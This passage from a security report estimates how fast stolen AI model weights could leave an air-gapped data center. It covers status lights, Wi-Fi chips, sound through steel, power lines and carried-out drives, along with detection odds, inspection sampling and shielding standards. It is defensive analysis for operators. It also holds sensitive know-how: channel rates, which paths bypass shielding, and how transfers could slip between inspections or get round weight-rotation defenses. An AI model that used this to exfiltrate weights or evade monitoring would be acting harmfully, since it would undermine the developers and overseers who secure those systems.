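Real equipment has fallen far short of such limits. BitJabber's best rate was about 1% of the 25 megabits per second calculated earlier for its band. At 1% of the 3.8 megabits per second limit, the rate would be roughly 40 kilobits per second, and the transfer would take about six years. This is a rough guess, because every radio test described so far used one transmitting computer, and a receiver that had to separate more than a thousand signals might do worse.

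### Antenna arrays and transmitters in phase

A thief could try to separate the servers' signals by direction, using several antennas. According to *MIMO IV*, also from the wireless textbook, the number of signals that can run in parallel is at most the number of receiving antennas or the number of transmitters, whichever is smaller, and separation brings little benefit when signals are weak. Even then, an array collects more power than a single antenna, and 100 antennas could in theory raise the SNR of one server's signal by 20 dB.

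Geometry limits the number further. Desgroseilliers, Lévêque and Preissmann (2013), in *Spatial Degrees of Freedom of MIMO Systems in Line-of-Sight Environment*, studied two square areas of equal size, one full of transmitters and the other full of receivers, with a clear line of sight between them. Once the distance is larger than the side of the squares, the number of separable signals is roughly

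m = A ÷ (λ × d)

Here A is the area of each square, λ is the wavelength and d is the distance. In their example, the squares are 100 m on a side and 300 m apart, and the wavelength is 10 cm. This gives about 333 signals, even though the simulation had 500 transmitters and 500 receivers. Their proof that no more signals are possible relies partly on an approximation that they justify but do not fully prove.

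At 800 MHz the wavelength is about 37 cm, so a receiving array 50 m across could separate about 67 signals from a hall of the same width 100 m away. A thief could not hide an array that large. An array 5 m across would separate about seven signals at the same distance. Seven is a rough guide for open space, not a firm maximum, because reflections from walls and metal racks can create additional paths.

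Transmitters could also cooperate by sending the same signal in phase, timed so that the wave peaks reach the receiver together. *Distributed Transmit Beamforming* (2021) reports that N equal transmitters can increase the received power by a factor of up to N², compared with N for independent signals. In the 50 kHz illustration, 1,000 servers in phase would have a limit of 664 kilobits per second, up from 173. In the 25 MHz band, the limit would be above 100 megabits per second.

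A gain this large would overturn most of the estimates above, but servers in a hall are badly suited to achieving it. One cycle at 800 MHz lasts 1.25 nanoseconds, and the waves must line up to within a fraction of that at the receiver. *Adaptive Distributed Transceiver Synchronization Over a 90 Meter Microwave Wireless Link* (2020) describes how transmitters running on their own clocks drift apart in frequency, so their signals move in and out of phase and most of the gain disappears. The average received power is then only N times that of one server.

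Radios built for the purpose can align their phases. *Distributed Radio Frequency Cooperation at the Wavelength Level Using Wireless Phase Synchronization* (2020) reports over 90% of the maximum gain with nodes that synchronize wirelessly. Such systems usually exchange signals with the destination to learn how each path shifts the phase, but a receiver outside an air gap has no link back to the servers. BitJabber's timing slips spoiled symbols that lasted 10 microseconds, and phase alignment needs timing thousands of times finer than that.

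### One camera and many status lights

Light works better than radio for a thief with many transmitters. A camera records each light in its own part of the picture, so a single camera can separate thousands of them even if they all use the same frequency.

At 60 frames per second and one bit per frame, each light carries at most 60 bits per second. A thousand lights carry 60 kilobits per second and take 4.2 years to send 1 TB. A network switch typically has two lights per port, according to *xLED*, so ten or eleven 48-port switches have about a thousand lights. To control them all, the attacker would need to run code on the network equipment as well as the servers.

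One bit per frame is generous. The *xLED* researchers needed two to three frames to read each bit reliably, and their own 60-frame camera managed only 15 bits per second per light. At that rate, a thousand lights would take 17 years. The total is the product of the frame rate, the bits per frame and the number of lights, so a change in any of them carries straight through:

| Frames per second | Bits per frame | Lights in view | Total rate | Time for 1 TB |
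|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1/3 | 1,000 | 20 kbit/s | 12.7 years |
| 60 | 1 | 1,000 | 60 kbit/s | 4.2 years |
| 60 | 1 | 10,000 | 600 kbit/s | 154 days |
| 1,000 | 1/3 | 1,000 | 333 kbit/s | 278 days |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 kbit/s | 93 days |

Reaching 3.1 megabits per second with an ordinary camera would take about 51,000 lights, the number on some 540 switches, all in view at once. That would be hard because racks stand in rows, so a camera in an aisle sees the fronts of the racks on either side and nothing in the next aisle. Lights far down the aisle appear at a sharp angle and crowd together in the picture. More cameras would cover more aisles, but each additional camera would have to stay in the hall for months.

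Faster cameras raise the limit but produce much more data. *Event Interval Modulation* (2025) reports that commercial cameras record 30 to 60 frames per second. High-speed models reach 1,000, but *Towards High-Speed Passive Visible Light Communication with Event Cameras and Digital Micro-Mirrors* (2024) notes that they record every pixel in every frame and that most of this data is redundant. A full-HD black-and-white recording at 1,000 frames per second comes to about 180 TB a day before compression, so the thief would have to decode it on the spot.

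Event cameras avoid this because they have no frame rate. Each pixel independently records only changes in brightness and when they happened. *Experimental Demonstration of Event-based Optical Camera Communication in Long-Range Outdoor Environment* (2025) reports 60 kilobits per second from one light at 200 m, 50 at 300 m and 20 at 400 m, with fewer than one wrong bit in a thousand. The light was a 26.5-lumen white LED driven by a dedicated controller, and the receiver processed only the pixels around it. A status light is much dimmer, and the router software in the *xLED* tests could switch one only a few thousand times per second.

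Ordinary cameras are therefore limited by their frame rate, but with a better receiver the limit is how fast the lights can signal. The fastest single indicator light in published tests sent 4 kilobits per second. If an event camera could read a thousand status lights at that rate, the total would be 4 megabits per second and 1 TB would take 23 days. None of these tests shows a camera reading close to a thousand fast lights at once.

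A plain light sensor is cheaper and faster than a camera, but it gains much less from extra lights because it measures only total brightness. *xLED* distinguished eight brightness levels from a router's seven lights, which gives three bits per reading, where a fast enough camera could get seven. A thousand lights would give at most 1,001 levels, or about ten bits, and in practice the steps between levels would be too small to measure. Total brightness grows in proportion to the number of lights, but the data per reading grows only with the logarithm of that number, as with many radio transmitters in one band.

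This channel is also the easiest to close because it depends on line of sight. *xLED* lists black tape over the lights as a countermeasure, though the tape makes faults harder for technicians to see.

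## Hidden transmitters and carried-out drives

All the channels described so far use parts already in the servers. An attacker who can place hardware in the facility can use parts built to transmit, which raises the best rates from hundreds of kilobits per second to many megabits per second. Someone has to get that hardware in, either through the supply chain or by carrying it in.

### A modified Wi-Fi chip

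In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025), Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues at Sorbonne University in Paris describe their prototype of a chip that leaks the model it is running. The chip combines an AI accelerator with a Wi-Fi radio and is meant for edge devices, which are small devices that run AI models themselves instead of sending data to a server. The chip's designer or manufacturer, either on their own initiative or paid by someone else, adds a connection between the memory that holds the weights and the radio. Each Wi-Fi frame (a packet of data) that the device sends then carries one byte of the weights, and a receiver within Wi-Fi range, roughly 30 to 50 m indoors, collects the bytes.

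The rate comes from the timing of Wi-Fi. A frame with a full load of 1,500 bytes takes about 244 microseconds to send, and the pauses and the acknowledgement around it take another 78. One byte every 322 microseconds makes 3,105 bytes per second, or about 25 kilobits per second. Barbaza and colleagues calculated their transfer times from this figure:

| Model | Task | Size | Time to send once |
|---|---|---|---|
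| LeNet-5, 8-bit | Reading handwritten digits | 61 KB | 20 seconds |
| LeNet-5, 32-bit | Reading handwritten digits | 247 KB | 79 seconds |
| YOLO11n | Detecting objects | 10.5 MB | 56 minutes |
| Gesture network | Recognizing hand and arm gestures | 17.0 MB | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| MobileNetV3-Large | Classifying images | 21.9 MB | 1 hour 58 minutes |

The prototype had no AI accelerator because the circuit board had no room for one, so the team supplied the weights from outside. Barbaza and colleagues argue that this makes no difference, since the leak only needs access to the memory where the weights are stored. That is reasonable for a small chip that holds a whole model, but a frontier model is spread over many accelerators, and an altered chip could read only the part in its own memory. The parts could still all be in one rack. MIRI notes that one modern rack has enough accelerator memory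 for more than two copies of the largest models.

Noise increased the number of copies the receiver needed. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, fewer than one bit in 100 million arrived wrong, and one copy was enough for every model. At 20 dB, about the minimum for fast Wi-Fi, about seven bits in 10,000 were wrong, and only the 8-bit LeNet-5 kept its accuracy with a single copy. For the other models, the receiver had to collect several copies and take a majority vote on each bit. Three copies were enough for the 32-bit LeNet-5, and nine for all the models. Sending nine copies of MobileNetV3-Large would take almost 18 hours.

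MobileNetV3-Large began to lose accuracy at an error rate below one in ten million, or fewer than 18 wrong bits in the whole file. This is probably because one wrong exponent bit in the 32-bit format can make a weight enormous. The 8-bit LeNet-5 tolerated about ten times more errors than the 32-bit version. Frontier weights stored at 4 or 8 bits may also be less fragile than these 32-bit models, but the tests didn't include a language model.

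Sending nine copies of the file to correct errors adds 800% redundancy. At seven wrong bits in 10,000, the formula for the usable share gives a minimum redundancy of under 1%, so an estimate for a better-designed channel should leave out the factor of nine.

The largest model in the test is about 23,000 times smaller than the central payload of 500 GB. At 3,105 bytes per second, with no errors or interruptions, the five payloads for a one-trillion-parameter model would take:

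| Payload | Transfer time |
|---|---|
| 2 TB | 20 years |
| 1 TB | 10 years |
| 500 GB | 5.1 years |
| 144 GB | 1.5 years |
| 12.5 GB (speculative) | 47 days |

BitJabber needs no added hardware and is 12 times faster than the altered chip at close range, but the altered chip's signal reaches as far as ordinary Wi-Fi.

The rate also depends on how much other data the device sends. With full frames, leaking 500 GB would take 500 billion frames, which would carry 750 TB of ordinary data. Shorter frames would speed up the leak. Frames with no payload would take about 98 microseconds each, including the pauses, so the device would leak about 10,200 bytes per second and take 19 months to leak 500 GB. More altered chips would not help if they shared one Wi-Fi channel, because Wi-Fi devices wait for the channel to be free before they transmit.

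The simplest defense for a data center is to have no Wi-Fi. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues bans wireless devices from the areas that hold protected models and requires operators to remove or disable the wireless parts of all other equipment. A chip without a working radio could not leak weights this way, whatever else its manufacturer had added.

### Transmitters built for speed

The leak is slow because each frame carries only one stolen byte. The same Wi-Fi link carries ordinary data at about 37 megabits per second, fast enough to send 500 GB in about 30 hours. An attacker who brings a separate radio into the hall could in principle send at ordinary radio speeds, subject to the distance and shielding losses described earlier.

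Sound and electrical wiring can also carry data out. MIRI collected the data rates that engineers have reached with piezoelectric transducers, which turn electrical signals into vibrations and back. The engineers built these links for communication rather than data theft. The times below assume that the link runs continuously at its top rate.

| Route | Rate | Test conditions | 1 TB | 500 GB | 144 GB |
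|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound in steel | 17.37 Mbit/s | Through 63.5 mm | 5.3 days | 2.7 days | 18 hours |
| Sound in steel, water and steel | 4 Mbit/s | Across the layers | 23 days | 12 days | 3.3 days |
| Sound in aluminum | 2 Mbit/s | Through 50 mm | 46 days | 23 days | 6.7 days |
| Ultrasound in air | 800 kbit/s | 0.7 m | 116 days | 58 days | 17 days |
| Ultrasound in air | 180 kbit/s | 6 m | 1.4 years | 257 days | 74 days |
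| Sound in steel, fluid and steel | 19.2 kbit/s | Two 5 mm plates, 100 mm apart | 13 years | 6.6 years | 1.9 years |

The data rate through steel, which MIRI credits to Lawry and colleagues (2013), is 58 times BitJabber's best and would transfer the central payload in under three days.

The test conditions were favorable, however. In the tests through solid metal, the transducers sat on clean, flat surfaces with gel between them and the metal. The signal crossed a few centimeters, so the receiver had to touch the other side of the same piece of metal. A building offers few paths like that from a server to the outside. Two tests in the table, both through steel, liquid and steel, had rates that differed by a factor of about 200, so the rate from one setup is a poor guide to the rate in another. The 4 Mbit/s test sent sound across the water layer, but a signal in a cooling loop would have to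 travel along the pipe. MIRI found few strong tests of sound sent along pipes.

These results affect the value of shielding, because a steel enclosure that blocks radio waves can carry ultrasound well if a transducer touches it on each side. The 88 dB loss quoted earlier for a metal panel applies only to sound that arrives through the air. To limit sound travelling through solids, MIRI proposes leaving air between racks and placing vibration isolation under them. For cooling water, it proposes a tank in which the water falls through air, which breaks the path for both sound and electrical signals.

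A modem can send data over power lines much faster than varying a server's load can. MIRI cites household power-line modems and treats multiple megabits per second as a minimum for such equipment. At 1 megabit per second, sending 1 TB takes 93 days and 500 GB takes 46. These speeds depend on high frequencies, so the power filters described earlier would limit the modem to roughly 67 kilobits per second, the rate calculated for a 10 kHz band at 20 dB.

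MIRI has only a calculated rate for an electrical signal sent through the cooling water, and it says nobody has independently verified the calculation. Assuming a 2 m water path, a 100 kHz band and a signal-to-noise ratio of 34 dB, MIRI gets about 1.5 megabits per second, but the Shannon–Hartley formula gives about 1.1 for those inputs. Both figures are theoretical limits, and MIRI uses "hundreds of kbps" as its cautious estimate.

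The fastest channel would be an undeclared optical fiber, which would carry 500 GB in 10 seconds with an ordinary 400-gigabit transceiver. Such a fiber is a network connection, so its presence would mean that the air gap had failed.

A hidden transmitter has to connect to a machine that can read the weights, or receive them from software on one. Accelerators that decrypt weights only inside the chip would therefore block transmitters of any speed, unless the attacker had altered the accelerator itself. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism.

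### A drive carried out by hand

RAND reports that data stolen from air-gapped networks typically leaves on USB drives. One portable drive can hold any of the five payloads, since multi-terabyte drives are ordinary consumer products. If copying 500 GB and walking out with it takes an hour in total, the average rate is about 1.1 gigabits per second, which is 64 times the record rate through steel and about 3,700 times BitJabber's best rate.

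Compression decides whether theft over a slow channel takes months or decades, but it matters much less to a thief with a drive, who can take the unquantized 2 TB copy and skip the repair that an extremely compressed file needs. A larger model doesn't help the defender much. At 16 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 TB, which might require a second drive.

So bit rate is no longer the obstacle. The thief has to reach a machine that will write the weights to a drive, and then get the drive past whoever checks people leaving. The cases that RAND collected show that people do get physical access to sensitive systems:

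- Attackers posing as overnight janitors installed devices that record keystrokes at the London offices of the Sumitomo Mitsui bank.
- Press reports allege that a mechanic plugged in a USB device as part of the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear program.
- Robbers broke into a data facility in Chicago, incapacitated the guard and took server equipment. It was the site's fourth break-in in two years.
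- Companies have thrown away hard drives without properly destroying the data on them.

RAND also cites a US database of more than 20,000 data breaches, of which almost 12% involved some physical element. The cases above are evidence about how often ordinary precautions fail, but none involved frontier model weights, and the sites were less protected than an SL5 facility would be.

Insiders are the harder problem because they have permission to be in the room. At SL5, RAND calls for data-transfer policies strict enough to stop even people with approved access from taking out large amounts of data. Some of its experts said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

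The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires two authorized people in the protected area at all times and a continuous escort for everyone else. An insider would then need an accomplice or a careless colleague. Operations on the weights also require approval from two people. According to the draft, private companies can vet staff only to a limited depth, and it leaves open whether governments would have to help.

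The draft also limits how much data each isolated area that holds weights may send out over the network, and it requires larger transfers to travel on encrypted physical media. Drives holding complete models could therefore routinely leave the building. A thief who took one would need only the key, which could be sent out through a channel far too slow for weights, so protecting the keys matters as much as guarding the drives. For the accelerators, the draft requires keys to be kept in dedicated hardware that the host computer cannot read.

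### Inspections

RAND's security levels add controls on outside devices in stages. At SL3, which aims to stop criminal groups and insiders, staff routinely sweep the premises for unauthorized devices. At SL4, the operator bans devices near the systems that store the weights. SL5 adds rigorous device inspections, supervised access for everyone, and hardware with most of its communication functions disabled. In 2024, RAND judged that no organization could yet reach SL5.

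These measures deal mainly with devices that people bring in. For parts that arrive inside the servers, Thiergart and colleagues require critical hardware to be inspected before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. The operator also tests a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. Those tests check that the security features work, for example that the chip rejects unsigned code, but they don't check for added circuits.

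Inspectors can compare a part with one they know to be good, which MIRI describes as established practice against counterfeit electronics. Barbaza and colleagues are less hopeful about chips like theirs, because the buyer has no trusted original to compare against if the designer or manufacturer made the change. They also note that examining a chip layer by layer is slow and expensive and destroys the chip. Their pessimism may not fully apply to a large AI company, which can demand more from its suppliers than the buyer of a small wireless device can.

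Most operators could inspect only a sample of their hardware. MIRI gives the probability of finding at least one altered item as

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the share of items that are altered and n is the number inspected. The formula assumes that an inspection always finds an alteration that is there. Suppose a facility has 1,000 racks and inspectors take apart 10 of them. If 10% of the racks contain a transmitter, the chance of finding one is 65%. If only one rack does, the chance is 1%, and the inspectors would have to check 950 racks to reach 95%.

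Sampling therefore suits MIRI's setting, in which a state that cheats on a treaty would want many machines to communicate. It works much less well against a thief, who may need only one transmitter. The number needed depends on the bit rate. Moving 500 GB in 30 days at the rate of the Sorbonne chip would take 63 transmitters, even if their rates added up perfectly. With one in each of 63 racks, a sample of 10 racks would find at least one transmitter about 48% of the time, and a sample of 50 about 96%. At 17 megabits per second, one transmitter is more than enough. Defenses that force an attacker to use slow transmitters therefore also make inspections more effective.

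### What enclosures and filters cost

MIRI proposes protecting each block of eight racks with a sheet-metal enclosure, power filters, jammers and sensors, and estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000. At $4 million per rack, that is 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the hardware inside.

Each block in its example holds 576 GPUs. The 83,000 GPUs at Meta's site would fill about 144 such blocks, and the parts would cost $5 million to $22 million.

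MIRI estimates that the steel for one enclosure would cost a few hundred dollars, and expects power filters, and perhaps the electronics for jamming and monitoring, to make up most of the cost. Filters also account for much of the uncertainty. Manufacturers mostly make them to order by hand, so MIRI worked out the lower end of its range from the components and doubled it to cover assembly and testing. For its prices, MIRI assumes mass production for AI clusters worldwide, which does not exist yet.

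The estimate came out of a three-week research sprint, and MIRI expects that anyone relying on the design would first build a prototype and try to defeat it. The total excludes guards, which MIRI thinks reliable access control needs, and destructive inspection. Taking apart 10 racks puts about $40 million of hardware at risk each time, more than the parts would cost for every enclosure at a site the size of Meta's. For training clusters, MIRI also considers converting every optical signal that leaves an enclosure. That would cost a single-digit percentage of the servers' price, so the figure of under 1% cannot include it.

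The cheap enclosure is also designed to a lower standard than an SL5 facility, since MIRI's design allows leaks of a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, stealing 500 GB would take 25 years and stealing 144 GB about seven. Thiergart and colleagues instead require racks that weaken signals by 100 dB from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, although they list how much shielding is necessary as an open question. Their draft gives no price for such racks, and MIRI's estimate can't be used for them.

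## Judging whether a transfer time is short enough

Whether 44 days is short enough for a thief, or 15 months is too long, depends on how fast the weights lose value, how likely the operator is to notice the transfer before it ends, and how long the operator needs to keep the weights secret. The transfer-time formula gives a test for each factor.

### The deadline

Stolen weights lose value as other developers catch up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A thief who needs longer than that to copy a newly released model could wait and download an open model of similar ability.

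Four months is about 1.05 × 10^7 seconds, so a channel has to carry about 760 kilobits per second to move 1 TB (8 × 10^12 bits) in that time. A transfer that takes the full four months leaves the thief with no lead, so the table also gives the rates for two months, which would leave half the lead. It includes the rates for a year as well, in case rivals take longer to catch up.

| Payload | Rate to finish in two months | In four months | In one year |
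|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB | 3,040 kbit/s | 1,520 kbit/s | 507 kbit/s |
| 1 TB | 1,520 kbit/s | 760 kbit/s | 254 kbit/s |
| 500 GB | 760 kbit/s | 380 kbit/s | 127 kbit/s |
| 144 GB | 219 kbit/s | 110 kbit/s | 37 kbit/s |
| 12.5 GB (speculative) | 19 kbit/s | 9.5 kbit/s | 3.2 kbit/s |

Among the channels demonstrated on stock hardware, only BitJabber comes near the rates needed for the larger payloads. At 300 kilobits per second, with the antenna beside the machine, it would move 144 GB in 44 days and leave the thief about 11 weeks of the four-month lead. The 500 GB file would arrive a month too late. At BitJabber's through-the-wall rate of 100 kilobits per second, even 144 GB would take 133 days, 11 days too long. That margin is too small to be reassuring, because the four-month lead is itself a rough estimate. However, a thief who compressed a trillion-parameter model to 144 GB would also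 use up some of the lead repairing it.

The four-month figure can mislead because it describes general capability. Open models may lag further behind in a particular skill, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and a state might want the weights for that skill alone.

The figure is also of little use for models that a laboratory never releases, because outsiders can't tell how far everyone else is behind them. Thiergart and colleagues treat this situation as a primary case for SL5. They have in mind a laboratory that is close to fully automating AI research, where the models' value comes increasingly from in-house research and less from serving customers.

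Even if a model is eventually released, a thief may start before then. If a laboratory uses the model internally for three months first, a thief who begins on the first day has seven months. Moving 500 GB in that time requires about 217 kilobits per second, which BitJabber has exceeded at close range. The lag would also grow if the developers of open models stopped publishing their weights. All of these corrections give the thief more time, so a defender should also check the one-year column.

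### The chance of getting caught

A transfer that lasts for months has to go unnoticed for months. Brown and colleagues describe this with a single number, p, the probability that the defender notices the theft on any given day. If p is the same every day and each day is independent of the others, a transfer that takes T days succeeds with probability

success = (1 − p)^T

Brown and colleagues count a theft as a failure if the defender catches it partway, because they assume part of a model is worth far less than the whole.

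They set p at 0.1% a day and call the value highly situational. Their scenario is also a different kind of theft, in which the attacker has broken into the servers of a public AI service and hides the weights in the answers sent to as many as 200,000 fake accounts. Their value doesn't directly apply to a receiver hidden in a data center, so the table shows a range.

| Transfer | Days | Success at p = 0.1% | At 1% | At 5% |
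|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 GB at 300 kbit/s | 44 | 96% | 64% | 10% |
| 144 GB at 100 kbit/s | 133 | 88% | 26% | 0.1% |
| 500 GB at 300 kbit/s | 154 | 86% | 21% | 0.04% |
| 500 GB at 100 kbit/s | 463 | 63% | 1% | Practically 0 |
| 1 TB at 100 kbit/s | 926 | 40% | 0.009% | Practically 0 |

If the daily chance of detection is 1%, a thief has even odds of going undetected for 69 days. The odds then shift quickly in the defender's favor, but any transfer that meets the four-month deadline still has at least a 29% chance of success.

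The formula can also give the p that a defender needs. To hold the thief's chance of success to q over T days, the defender needs

p = 1 − q^(1/T)

Holding a 122-day transfer to a 5% chance takes a p of about 2.4% a day. For the 44-day transfer it takes 6.5%.

Because T is an exponent, compression greatly increases the chance of success. Halving the payload halves T, which raises the success probability to its square root, for example from 1% to 10%. With the upper-end values from Brown and colleagues for a text-only service, a model the size they assume for GPT-4 would take 6,000 days to steal at 16 bits per parameter, with a 0.25% chance of success. After 32-fold compression, it would take 188 days, with an 83% chance.

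#### Why p is unlikely to be constant or independent

The formula assumes that the chance of detection each day is independent of what happened on earlier days, but gaps in a defender's monitoring tend to last. Sensors that don't cover the frequency band in use will miss the signal every day. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the defender has the right sensors, and that p is 2% a day with them and zero without them. The average p is still 1%, but the 133-day transfer now succeeds 53% of the time instead of 26%, and the 926-day transfer succeeds 50% of the time instead of almost never.

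For a given average p, uncertainty about the true p always raises the thief's chances, and it matters most for long transfers. An operator who has never tested its sensors against a real covert transmission should not put much trust in the small numbers on the right of the table.

The risk of detection also varies from day to day. Brown and colleagues point out that the defender could notice the computing work needed to compress the weights on the servers, so p may be high before the first bit leaves. One inspection every 90 days, with a 60% chance of finding the receiver, averages out to the same 1% a day, but a 44-day transfer could fall entirely between two inspections. The unannounced inspections that MIRI proposes prevent thieves from planning around that gap, because nobody outside the inspection team knows when the next one is due.

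Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model also leaves out how more activity by the attacker might raise p. Adding transmitters is one example. One BitJabber link at 100 kilobits per second needs 926 days to send 1 TB, while 31 links need about 30 days, which meets the deadline. If each receiver runs its own independent 1% risk every day, the chance of success is 0.009% in both cases, because the receivers spend a total of 926 days in place. But if one sweep of the hall would find all 31 receivers, they share much of the risk, and the faster transfer is safer for the thief.

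#### Changing and marking the weights

A slow transfer also gives the operator time to change the weights while the thief is copying them. Brown and colleagues tested a defense in which the server regularly rewrites parts of the model in a mathematically equivalent form, so the model's answers stay the same but pieces copied in different weeks no longer fit together.

They also found a way around the defense. Standard linear algebra can bring the pieces partly back to a common form, and for one layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, tens of retraining steps were enough to recover useful weights. Recovering the whole model at once looked much harder. The defense makes theft harder but does not rule it out. It also fails if the thief can keep an unchanging copy on the isolated network, so the operator has to keep track of every copy.

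Brown and colleagues prefer a forensic watermark, a hidden 128-bit record of where a copy of the weights was and when. It takes about a tenth of a second to compute on one GPU. It survived further training in their tests, but they did not test deliberate removal. A watermark doesn't change the odds in the table because it only helps after the theft, though it could deter a thief who wants to stay anonymous.

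### How much leakage an operator can tolerate

The third test assumes that nobody will notice the transfer, so it suits an operator who doubts its own sensors. The operator chooses how long the weights must stay secret and divides the payload by that time to get the maximum leakage rate. Keeping a 144 GB payload secret for five years requires total leakage under 1.15 × 10^12 bits ÷ 1.58 × 10^8 seconds, or about 7 kilobits per second.

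The five-year figure is a judgment call. It is far longer than the four-month lag, which allows for models that the laboratory never releases. The right-hand column below divides each limit among the 144 eight-rack blocks that a site the size of Meta's would have.

| Payload | Total leakage for a five-year hold | Share of each of 144 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TB | 101 kbit/s | 705 bits/s |
| 1 TB | 51 kbit/s | 352 bits/s |
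| 500 GB | 25 kbit/s | 176 bits/s |
| 144 GB | 7.3 kbit/s | 51 bits/s |
| 12.5 GB (speculative) | 0.63 kbit/s | 4.4 bits/s |

The limit applies to the combined rate of all channels, including radio, power cables, sound and data hidden in legitimate network traffic. It should be based on the smallest model on the network that is worth stealing. DeepSeek V4 Flash would shrink to about 41 GB at 1.15 bits per parameter, if compression that extreme works on such a model. The five-year limit for 41 GB is about 2 kilobits per second.

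MIRI would tolerate covert channels of single-digit kilobits per second, partly because they are too slow for the usual ways of splitting a training run between machines and nearly useless for secretly running a model across several machines. That reason makes sense for a treaty against hidden computing.

For weight theft, single-digit kilobit rates fall on both sides of the threshold of 7 kilobits per second. Transferring 144 GB takes 18 years at 2 kilobits per second and four years at 9.

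MIRI's limit also applies to a rack or a block of racks. If a large site had 144 blocks, each leaking 5 kilobits per second, and a thief could receive every leak separately, the combined 720 kilobits per second would carry 500 GB in 64 days. Getting 144 receivers into position and keeping them there would be hard, but an operator who adopts MIRI's figure for weight security should apply it to the whole site.

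To check a site against such a limit, the operator can rearrange the Shannon–Hartley formula to give the highest signal-to-noise ratio that a channel may have:

SNR = 2^(C ÷ B) − 1

Here C is the tolerable rate and B is the bandwidth. In the 25 MHz band of the BitJabber tests, limiting the rate to 7.3 kilobits per second requires a signal about 37 dB below the noise. In a stricter example from MIRI, limiting a 1 GHz band to 1 kilobit per second requires a signal 62 dB below the noise.

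The operator can't measure a signal that nobody is sending yet. MIRI therefore starts from the strongest signal an attacker could send without detection, subtracts the enclosure's losses, and compares the result with the jamming power. The operator controls the enclosure and the jamming and can measure both. The signal strength is a judgment, and a 10 dB error in it changes the permitted leakage by a factor of ten.

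### What the standards ask for

Thiergart and colleagues come closest to turning the tolerable leak rate into a rule. Their draft caps the data leaving each isolated area. The cap is meant to make theft take too long even if nobody notices the attempt. Hardware enforces it, and operators set it based on the model's size and the attackers they expect.

The draft gives no numbers and lists the specific thresholds among its open questions. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that the approach assumes the model is much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. If it isn't, the operator needs other controls.

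The cap limits network traffic but not leaks through radio waves or power draw. For those, the draft calls for radio shielding and dedicated power conditioning under TEMPEST, the US government's program for protecting equipment against unintentional signal leaks.

That definition leaves out covert channels, whose signals are deliberate. Shielding a room weakens both deliberate and unintentional signals, but a laboratory test of a server running ordinary software would not show how strongly malicious code could make it transmit. The draft also doesn't specify which TEMPEST zone class the protected areas should meet, so it doesn't yet give operators a maximum emission level.

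RAND's 2024 report lists similar measures for SL5, including noise injection and time delays against side channels, answers that always take the same time to compute, and protection equal to that for the most sensitive US classified information. Its experts had what RAND calls a "heated debate" about limiting the output of systems that can reach the weights. Some thought limits would be extremely useful and possible without much harm to legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to it.

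The number of users an output cap allows may explain why they could disagree. Brown and colleagues estimate that an average user of a text-only service receives ten pages, or 240,000 bits, a day. A cap of 7.3 kilobits per second would allow about 2,600 such users. If packet inspection held hidden data to a tenth of the traffic, as Brown and colleagues assume, the cap could be ten times higher and allow about 26,000. A laboratory that uses a model only for its own research could work within either limit, but a public service with the 100 million daily users they assume could not.

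RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a facility for the narrower case of running finished models at SL5. It would have strict partitions between its parts, data diodes (devices that let data flow in only one direction) and communication protocols with mathematical proofs of correctness. RAND says operators could build such facilities today with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach.

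The design's drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A data diode does not block physical emissions, but fixed software is particularly helpful against covert channels, because a channel on unmodified hardware needs a program to drive it.

The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson, published for comment in July 2026, is less demanding. It notes that some high-security data centers can limit the rate of traffic through their gateways, and it mentions air gaps only as a measure operators sometimes need to protect sensitive training data. It sets no numerical limit on output and no requirement on emissions. Guo and Tomlinson describe it as groundwork for later guidelines and acknowledge that established standards for AI data centers don't exist yet. An operator who wants a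 numerical limit in 2026 therefore has to calculate one.

### Secrets small enough for slow channels

Secrets other than keys could also leak at rates too slow for weights. The table compares some smaller secrets with the 144 GB payload. The sizes of the code and notes are rough assumptions.

| Secret | Size | At 1 bit/s | At 1 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 4 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
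| Ten lines of code | 4,000 bits | 1.1 hours | 4 seconds |
| Ten pages of notes | 240,000 bits | 2.8 days | 4 minutes |
| 1 MB of source code | 8 million bits | 93 days | 2.2 hours |
| 144 GB of weights | 1.15 × 10^12 bits | 36,500 years | 36 years |

Some keys leak without malicious software. MIRI cites a 2013 attack in which researchers recovered encryption keys from the high-pitched sound a computer's electronics made while it was using the keys. Guo and Tomlinson list side-channel leaks of login credentials among the known weaknesses of baseboard management controllers, small processors that let administrators control a server remotely, independently of its operating system. A thief with those credentials might not need a covert channel for the weights.

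Algorithmic ideas are almost as small as keys and can be very useful to a rival. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. According to the report, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A developer who learns the latest methods early can train a comparable model for less and may have no use for the stolen weights. RAND notes that the architecture is also small enough for an engineer to leave with it in their head.

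Limiting the leak rate can't protect secrets this small. To keep a 256-bit key safe for five years by that method alone, an operator would have to hold total leakage to about one bit a week. Changing the key later doesn't help if the thief already has a drive encrypted with the old one. The operator has to keep malicious code from reading the key at all, which is the purpose of the dedicated key hardware that Thiergart and colleagues require. Ideas can't be kept inside a chip, because people have to work with them. For ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalization, which reduces the number of people and machines that hold the complete idea.
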